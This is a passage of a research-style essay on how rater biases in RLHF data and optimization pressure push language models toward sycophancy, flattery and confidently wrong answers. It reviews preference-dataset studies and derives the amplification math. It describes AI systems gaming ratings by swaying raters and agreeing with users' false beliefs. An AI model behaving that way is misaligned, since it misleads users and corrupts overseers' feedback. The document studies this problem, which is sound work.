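If the fault is in the reward, counting only one rating does not correct the errors in that rating. The remedy would be better measurement, such as giving raters more time or correcting for known biases, and the horizon could stay at one turn. If the response changes the person, it helps set the standard by which it is scored. Better measurement cannot settle that case, because an accurate reading of Bob after the response really is 100. Somebody has to decide whether to count Bob as he was before the response or as he is after it.

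Either way, the response that sways the rater gets a higher reward in the same turn, so training makes such responses more frequent. The skeptic's point affects the remedy, but a short horizon still does not remove the incentive.

The line between the two cases is also less clear than the objection assumes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A café owner with no settled view about how much risk is acceptable may have no earlier preference for the rating to misrepresent, and the answer's wording helps to create one.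 But whether the street will be closed for a year doesn't depend on how anyone asks, and if a rating rises because the user is wrong about that, "faulty reward" is the better description.

### When is persuasion legitimate?

A good answer often changes somebody's mind within a turn. Suppose the honest criticism of the café plan includes figures for passing trade, and the user checks them, drops the plan and raises the rating from 6 to 8. The response got a higher rating by changing the user's beliefs, but few people would call this manipulation.

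The usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation depends on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through evidence that convinces a person only if it withstands their scrutiny, whereas manipulation undermines their ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

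A per-turn objective doesn't make this distinction. If the system had invented the figures for passing trade and the user had not checked them, the rating might still have risen to 8. Training can reward true reasons more than false ones only to the extent that raters can tell them apart before giving the rating. Raters are more likely to manage this for code they can run than for a forecast about a street.

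Asking what the system's makers intended may not help either. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge influence that arises from an interaction when no human intention explains it. A developer who trains on ratings may never have wanted the false reassurance. Testing whether the reasons survive scrutiny still works then.

Bob's numbers don't determine whether influence is legitimate either. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100 and no nudge at 10. Once energized, she scores the nudge at 100 and no nudge at −100. Many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories, but a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike.

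The study considers a cautious rule that allows influence only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. The rule protects Bob. It permits a system to encourage someone stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher, if all of that person's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. It also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana, because she objects while she is tired.

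## Do raters reward agreement, flattery and confidence over accuracy?

A system gains by swaying its rater within a turn only if raters score some influential responses above better ones. The café example, in which praise earned an 8 and honest criticism a 6, used invented numbers. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in real ratings, mostly by examining which of two responses people chose. They find that raters slightly favor agreement and miss many errors in confident text. But raters tend to prefer a correction to an agreeable falsehood if the correction includes an explanation and the error is not too hard to see.

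### How much does agreement help?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that had already been used for training. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses in each comparison. The researchers took 15,000 of these comparisons and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, better written or closer to what the user already believed. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

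The model gives each feature a weight, written α. For each pair, φ is 1 if response A has more of that feature, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they are level. The probability that a rater prefers A is

σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50 percent. On 1,000 comparisons outside the fitted sample, the model predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, managed about 72 percent, so the 23 features predict the raters' behavior about as well as a far larger model does.

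Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. If agreement with the user raised a response's chances from 50 to 56 percent, and truthfulness raised them from 50 to 55, their weights in log-odds would be about 0.24 and 0.20. Agreement would then slightly outweigh truthfulness, and a response that agreed with a mistaken user would beat a more truthful one 51 percent of the time.

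The exact ranking of the features depended on the analysis. Leaving out part of the data or one of the features sometimes made authoritative wording a better predictor of preference than agreement. GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness labels, and where it mislabeled which response was true, the analysis would probably understate how much raters valued truth.

A larger difficulty is that agreement is often correct. When a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a rater is right to prefer a response that agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. A language model first classified each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two tests, the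 model's judgments matched human judgments about 92 and 93 percent of the time.

The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF and to two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask their own questions and vote between two chatbots' answers. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was created to study differing values. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

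| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. The figure for HH-RLHF is close to 56 percent, the highest that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, although they held the other features constant and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not. The two teams analyzed the same dataset three years apart with quite different methods, and both found a real but small lean toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of four preference datasets, in which preferred responses were slightly more sycophantic. A reward model can still learn a small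 lean from the comparisons, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that reward gaps in favor of agreement are common.

### Agreement with a user who is wrong

Raters might favor agreement mostly when the user is right, so an average over all claims can't show whether they choose agreement over accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore calculated the same gap separately for different kinds of claim.

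| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

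Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF preferred agreement most when the user was right, and had almost no preference for it when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, wrong claims about moral or personal matters produced the largest gap in the table. Community Alignment annotators slightly penalized agreement with such claims. They also penalized agreement with unsupported claims that users made about themselves, by 7.7 points, which is direct evidence that raters don't always reward flattery.

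Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. That is fair, but the case against relying on short horizons only requires raters to like flattery in some situations. A policy chooses a response for each prompt, so it can learn to agree where raters reward agreement and correct the user elsewhere. It can learn this from a gap of 23 points in one kind of conversation, even if the average gap is small.

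Raters preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, which users often make obvious in the first sentence of the prompt. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Sycophancy can also arise when raters judge well. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will have good reason to reward agreement. A reward model trained on their choices may then learn a broader rule, that agreement is good, and apply it to users who are mistaken.

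The datasets may differ so much because Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to questions they asked themselves, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. People may care more about hearing that they behaved well when the behavior was their own. But the datasets also differ in the questions, the models and the instructions to raters, so comparing them can't show whether this is the cause.

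The responses in these datasets also came from ordinary use, and nobody had selected them for how well they persuaded raters. A system under training might eventually produce much more persuasive ones. Sharma and colleagues tried to anticipate this with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision. For each, a model wrote 4,096 responses agreeing with the user, and a reward model picked the best. Crowdworkers then chose between this response and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

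The raters mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The reward model used in training Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the agreeable falsehood higher 45 percent of the time.

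When the correction came without an explanation, that reward model scored the falsehood higher for 95 percent of the misconceptions. This test compared a polished argument with a bare statement that the user is wrong, so the reward model may have been responding to detail and good writing as much as to agreement. When the correction included an explanation, the truthful answer scored higher in most cases, which is the more useful finding for a developer.

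The crowdworkers in this test were judging someone else's exchange and did not necessarily hold the misconceptions. The experiment therefore measures whether a convincing argument can fool an outsider, not whether people enjoy hearing that they are right. Sharma and colleagues expected outsiders to judge more reliably than the mistaken users. If so, the users' own ratings would favor the falsehood more often.

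### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

A preference dataset records which response someone chose but rarely why. Hall and Hart (2026) instead asked people separate questions about several of their reactions to a chatbot. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on chatbots that agree with their users. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behavior.

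People who talked with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

Training on users' answers to "Would you use this again?" would therefore favor validation, while training on the same users' answers to "How much did you learn?" would favor challenge. Developers can ask both questions right after the conversation, so neither requires a longer horizon. A general thumbs-up is probably closer to the first question, though Hall and Hart didn't test how people use it.

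These results are limited evidence about accuracy, because relationship problems seldom have a single correct answer and participants reported how much they felt they had learned, not whether they went on to make better decisions. The experiment also covered only one conversation about one kind of problem. Over several months, a challenging chatbot might earn more trust or become tiresome.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports three experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them or one that disagreed. The second experiment had 1,019 participants. People regarded the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. In the third experiment, the researchers separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed,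 and found that the validation was what made conversations enjoyable.

Participants correctly judged the chatbot that always argued against them to be biased, but missed the same fault in the chatbot that always took their side. Asking raters to mark down biased answers could therefore make matters worse by penalizing disagreement. Cheng (2025) likewise found that people rated sycophantic advice as higher in quality and trusted its source more.

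### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

A system can sound confident about anything, even when the user has revealed no opinion for it to agree with. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors from raters, as the earlier conjecture about RLHF implies.

The three researchers gave five language models the same kinds of task, which included summarizing news articles and answering how-to questions. A hidden instruction either told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, told it to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or gave no direction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models really made, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found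 a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in authoritative text, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors at eleven times the crowdworkers' rate in authoritative text, but at less than twice their rate in cautious text. The pattern was similar for responses that misrepresented the material in the request. When the wording was authoritative, crowdworkers reported this problem in 2.6 percent of responses and the researchers in 19.3 percent.

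The cautious responses may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. That would explain the researchers' results but not the crowdworkers', who thought the cautious responses were wrong more often than responses written without instructions about tone. The researchers concede that they weren't strictly unbiased, since they were checking their own hypothesis, but only a very large bias would produce a gap of this size.

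The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and nearly all of them passed the attention checks in the first part of the study, so they were not simply careless. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading two responses and checking each for seven kinds of error. The result describes the hurried judgment that paid annotation often produces, and people given an hour might do much better.

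In another test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response less relevant but didn't change whether its facts were true. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions. A tone that makes a good first impression could therefore make an answer seem more accurate.

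Missing an error doesn't by itself raise a rating, so the overall scores matter too. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers might sound more assertive, which would explain the correlation. However, the authoritative instruction also raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores. Some of that loss was probably deserved, because the cautious instruction increased refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and refusals are not very useful.

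In the first part of the study, refusing a reasonable request reduced the overall score more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A system trained on these scores would therefore do better to guess confidently than to decline, unless its guesses were wrong so often that raters noticed. Sharma and colleagues found similar evidence in a different dataset, where authoritative wording sometimes predicted preference better than anything else.

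Hosking and colleagues also saw a hint of this in trained models. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Another model, Command, sounded less assertive but earned comparable quality scores, so good ratings don't require confident wording.

They also cite an earlier comparison of answers to programming questions. People preferred the human answers in most cases, but they preferred ChatGPT's 39 percent of the time, even though 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. The result is more striking because programmers can test an answer by running it.

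### Mistakes that raters share

Developers often guard against unreliable raters by collecting several judgments of the same response. If one annotator is tired and another is in a hurry, their mistakes may cancel out. This doesn't work when all the annotators make the same mistake, such as overlooking an error in a confident answer, because their judgments will agree.

The study by Hosking and colleagues shows that agreement between annotators can be weak evidence of their accuracy. In the first part, annotators' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers describe as good. In the second part, the researchers found errors nearly five times as often as the crowdworkers did, even with no instruction about tone.

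Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also bias raters in one direction. By *rater state* they mean a person's mood, attention and emotional control while judging responses. Annotators who spend long periods with distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Their comparisons would then reflect their state as well as their view of the responses.

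The arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a certain response, f the share of judgments made under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The developer will observe

p₀ + f · δ.

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and raters not under strain would split evenly between a warmly validating answer and a more measured one. Strain affects a fifth of the judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those cases. The validating answer then wins 53 percent of the time. Collecting ten times as many judgments under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the three-point bias.

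Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together, which makes a large dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters who make one judgment each and work in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample by

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9,

so the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. The correlation does not enlarge the 3-point shift. It leaves the developer with much less certainty about the result than 1,000 raters would suggest, and comparing the raters with one another would not expose a bias that they all had.

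All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that strain changed anyone's choices in RLHF. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see violent or abusive material. Some of those workers may also compare chatbot responses, and some comparisons may involve prompts about abuse and self-harm, but public reports do not establish how often either happens.

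If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing content, and models trained on such ratings should become especially validating toward users in distress. If a model is equally warm about tax forms and bereavement, a general preference for friendliness is a better explanation. Testing the first prediction requires records of what individual raters saw and when, which outside researchers usually can't get.

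The rater is already under strain before reading anything, so a system that benefits from that strain is exploiting a weakness, like the café owner's fondness for praise, rather than changing the rater's mood.

### When do raters prefer the better answer?

Asking raters about errors before asking for a score makes them give accuracy more weight, even if they learn nothing new. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had first checked each response for a list of errors and from others who had not. In almost every category, the first group's scores followed the errors more closely. The effect is limited to errors that people notice, and the same study found that they miss most errors in authoritative text.

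Knowledge should help raters catch errors that a checklist doesn't reveal. Crowdworkers in the misconception test did best on the easier claims, where they were more likely to know or work out the truth. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers who checked responses found several times as many errors as the crowdworkers did. The researchers probably had more time and motivation as well as more expertise. Neither study varied these factors separately, so a developer would learn little from either about whether to hire specialists or give ordinary raters more time.

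Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing who rates and which comparisons go into training. This is plausible because, in their results, Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no average preference for agreement. A developer could also measure the preference for agreement separately for valid and invalid claims, and give more weight to comparisons where raters chose a needed correction. Neither step requires raters to become more careful, but the second needs a trustworthy judge of which claims are valid.

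People are sometimes willing to hear more than their own side. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, studied chatbots that present several viewpoints on the news to people with varying degrees of belief in conspiracies. Those with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well and to see the chatbots as useful, as Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*. This doesn't contradict the experiments on disagreeing chatbots, because presenting several viewpoints is gentler than telling someone that they are wrong. The finding suggests that a response can contain unwelcome information and still earn a good rating, which would reward a per-turn system for learning tact as well as flattery.

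Some of the warmth that raters reward is worth having. Huang, Xu and Hong, in *A Preliminary Study of Emotional Preferences for Chatbot Support Across Life Scenarios*, showed 51 people responses with no emotion, moderate emotion or deep emotion in twelve everyday situations. Participants often valued deep empathy, but in some situations they preferred a more moderate response. The sample is small, but the result fits the common-sense view that people want different things after a bereavement than when a spreadsheet formula fails. A rater who scores a comforting response highly may be judging it correctly, because the user needed comfort.

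Style can be a useful or misleading cue to accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues told models to use complex, technical language, they found errors in 18.6 percent of responses, compared with 25 percent when the models used simple words. Readers in that experiment would have been right to trust technical language a little more. Trusting authoritative language would have been a mistake, because the models were instructed to use that tone regardless of how reliable their answers were. Among people, confidence is often informative because a speaker who is regularly sure and wrong loses credibility. A system under a per-turn objective loses nothing by being confidently wrong unless raters catch the error at once.

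## How does training turn a slight bias in ratings into a strong habit?

Raters in the three public preference datasets favor agreement only slightly, choosing the more agreeable response in at most about 59 percent of untied comparisons. A model that gave the more agreeable response that often would be only mildly sycophantic, but reinforcement learning can train a model to nearly always give an answer that raters prefer only slightly. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, and their derivation uses only the reward for the current response.

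### The policy that training aims for

RLHF usually balances two goals. Training raises the expected reward, but it also penalizes the model for moving away from the *base policy*, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty limits how far the model can go in exploiting errors in the reward model. For a prompt x, training maximizes

expected r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π, π_base),

where y is a response and r is its reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy. It is the average of log(π/π_base) over the new policy's responses. The number β (beta) sets the *optimization pressure*. When β is small, the penalty dominates and the model barely changes. When β is large, the reward dominates.

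At the best policy, every response must be worth the same after the penalty, because otherwise moving probability to a more valuable one would raise the total. So r(x, y) − (1/β) · log(π/π_base) has the same value for all responses, and rearranging gives the optimal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(β · r) over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

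This formula has a reward r(x, y) for one response and no term for the user's next message or rating. Setting the horizon to one turn therefore leaves the formula unchanged.

### One prompt, worked through

In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. Muscle can't turn into fat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model agrees with the user in 30 percent of its responses and corrects them in the rest, and that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction 62 percent of the time.

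Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that raters prefer one response to another is

σ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function. A 62 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all agreeing responses have the same reward and all corrections have the same lower one.

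The formula for the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β at 1, they rise to 0.71, so the model agrees 41 percent of the time. With β at 4, they rise to 3.2, and it agrees 76 percent of the time. The table also includes a case where raters prefer the correction 62 percent of the time and one where the base model almost never agrees with the false belief.

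| β | Base model agrees 30%, raters favor agreement | Base model agrees 30%, raters favor correction | Base model agrees 1%, raters favor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 2% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 7% |
| 8 | 96% | 1% | 36% |

The split among raters stays the same, and only the strength of training changes. A weaker bias produces the same pattern more slowly. If raters preferred agreement 56 percent of the time, the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, agreement would reach 53 percent with β at 4 and 75 percent with β at 8.

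The same process makes a model more truthful when raters lean toward truthful answers, as the middle column shows, so stronger optimization isn't inherently biased toward flattery.

A model that is sure of the right answer also changes little at first. Shapira and colleagues point out that such confidence almost eliminates the effect. The last column suggests that confidence only delays the change if the pressure keeps rising, because the reward multiplies the odds of agreeing with the false belief by the same factor wherever they start. A model is completely protected only if it never agrees with the false belief, since its odds then stay at zero.

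In a theoretical analysis of the same formula, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a trained model reproduces the division among its raters when β is 1 and the base model starts out evenly divided. With no penalty, which corresponds to an infinite β, a 51 percent majority is enough for the model to give the preferred answer every time. They call the disappearance of the minority view *preference collapse*.

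They define β the other way round, as the weight of the penalty, as do many other papers. Their experiments used weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to pressures of 1, 2 and 10 here. At a pressure of 10, training would end at 98 percent agreement on the muscle prompt. Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, so real models may move less. As Xiao and colleagues note, stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same distorted target.

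### Which behavior becomes more common?

Real responses don't fall into two groups with one score each. Some corrections are excellent and some are rude, and an agreeing answer may be well written or absurd. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers any mixture. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z.

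The covariance, taken over the base model's responses, is positive if responses that agree tend to have larger values of exp(β · r) than responses that don't. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among high-reward responses, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily.

The result follows because training reweights each of the base model's responses by exp(β · r). The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of A · exp(β · r) divided by Z, the average of exp(β · r). Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, leaves the covariance of A and exp(β · r), divided by Z. The result holds for any measurable feature of a response, so A could instead mark confident wording or a false promise.

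When A is either 0 or 1, the change becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β · r) among agreeing and correcting responses. For the muscle prompt with β at 1, p(1 − p) is 0.21, m₁ is 1.65, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.19. The result is a rise of 11 percentage points, as in the table. The factor p(1 − p) explains why a confident model changes so little at first, since it falls from 0.21 to about 0.01 when p falls from 30 percent to 1 percent.

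Under weak pressure, the change in agreement is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. A small amount of training therefore increases agreement if agreement has the higher average reward. This simpler condition is the *mean-gap condition*.

Under strong pressure, average rewards can be a poor guide to what the model learns. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while 99 percent of corrections get 0 and the other 1 percent, which are outstanding, get 3. Agreement then has a much higher average reward. With β at 1, the model's agreement rises from 30 to 49 percent. With β at 2, it is only 39 percent, and with β at 3 it drops to 9 percent, because the model has learned to give the outstanding corrections that were once rare.

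If most flattery scores badly but a few flattering responses are extremely persuasive, strong optimization will find those few. The average bias in a preference dataset is therefore a poor guide to what a heavily optimized model will do.

### When raters prefer agreement but the reward doesn't

The reward gap has to come from the raters' choices. Raters directly compare the two kinds of response only in *mixed pairs*, where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing response wins, then average over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

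It might seem to follow that agreement gets the higher average reward whenever it wins most comparisons. But log-odds give great weight to near-certain defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are gently wrong and beat corrections 62 percent of the time. The tenth is grotesque flattery, which wins only once in 200 comparisons. Agreement wins 56 percent of mixed pairs overall. The average log-odds are

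0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × (−5.29) = −0.09,

so agreement has the lower average reward even though a majority prefers it.

Raters who reject crude flattery can still teach a model to flatter skillfully, so this exception is only partly reassuring. Very weak training would reduce agreement in the example, but only while β is below about 0.06. Above that, the model has mostly stopped producing the grotesque flattery, and the gently wrong responses become more common. With β at 1, the exact formula gives 39 percent agreement, slightly below the 41 percent in the original example.

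The Bradley–Terry model can also misrepresent people's preferences because it places every response on a single scale. This rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with such a cycle. The mixed pairs favor agreement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting reward model favors correction by 0.07.

They also prove that if all the probabilities for mixed pairs are between 10 and 90 percent, each percentage point of average error in the reward model can reduce the gap by at most about 0.11. If the raters' choices have a bias of 0.5, an average error of 2 points therefore leaves a gap of at least 0.28. With an average error of 5 points, the proof no longer guarantees any gap.

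These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward function that can take any shape, and training that reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model learns from a finite sample and has to extrapolate to responses unlike any in that sample. Its errors could make the drift toward agreement stronger or weaker than the theory predicts.

The bias is toward whatever the user appears to believe, so a positive gap doesn't require raters to share a political view or any other belief. A dataset could contain equal numbers of prompts from each side of a dispute and still teach a reward model to favor agreement with the user.

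### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also apply pressure without training the language model at all. In *best-of-N selection*, the model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method:

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

Here U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the given one, so the best response has a U of 1 and a middling response has a U of about 0.5. Raising U to a high power leaves substantial weight only on responses near the top. This formula describes the method exactly, while the formula for training assumes that the training run reaches its optimum.

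Suppose again that every agreeing response to the muscle prompt scores higher than every correction. The user then sees a correction only if all N sampled responses are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7 to the power N. The user sees agreement 76 percent of the time with four samples and more than 99 percent of the time with 16.

The size of the reward gap doesn't matter here, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Even with a gap of 0.01, the best of four responses would still agree 76 percent of the time, whereas training with β at 4 would raise agreement only from 30 to 31 percent. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting responses overlap, so agreement rises more slowly than in this example.

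### How often do reward models favor agreement?

The theory predicts what will happen once a reward model favors agreement, but we have to measure how often reward models do. Shapira and colleagues took questions from general-knowledge tests and added pressure from the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged a previous answer and asked whether the model was sure.

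For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of them. That proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The overall preference for correction fits the evidence that raters often prefer a correction that comes with an explanation.

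The instructions to support the user may also have made responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style rather than agreement. A model in training would also get higher ratings for that style, but it could use it while correcting the user.

To test whether the tilt predicts behavior, the researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts tilted toward agreement and less often on prompts tilted toward correction.

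This check is useful but not very strict. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the responses, so a completely different result would have been surprising. The test does show that a bias measured on one model's responses carried over to another's. The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that the bias caused the increase.

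Opposite tilts can also cancel out in an average. Suppose 35 percent of prompts behave like the first column of the earlier table and 65 percent like the middle one. With β at 4, average agreement is 30 percent, the same as before training. An overall sycophancy score would therefore show no change, even though the model now agrees 76 percent of the time on the first group of prompts and 5 percent of the time on the second.

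Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them newer, including the leader of a major public ranking. The researchers kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favored the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The older model did worst, but one newer model reached 58 percent, and the leader of the ranking reached 31 percent.

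Ignorance can't explain these results, because Fein and colleagues used only questions for which each reward model had already scored the right answer highest. The user's suggestion was enough to change that. They also tried to remove the bias by deleting the part of the model's internal activity most closely associated with agreement, but this couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

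They also found that all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer included such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. By the covariance theorem, a language model trained on these scores would become more assertive, including when it is wrong.

### Is preference training the main cause?

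If amplification were the main source of sycophancy, models should become clearly more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether models gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

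Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In four others the score fell, and in one it didn't change. Most of the sycophancy was already there after *supervised fine-tuning*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. On the advice test, for instance, SmolLM3's score rose from 41 to 77 percent by the end of fine-tuning, then fell to 74 percent with preference training.

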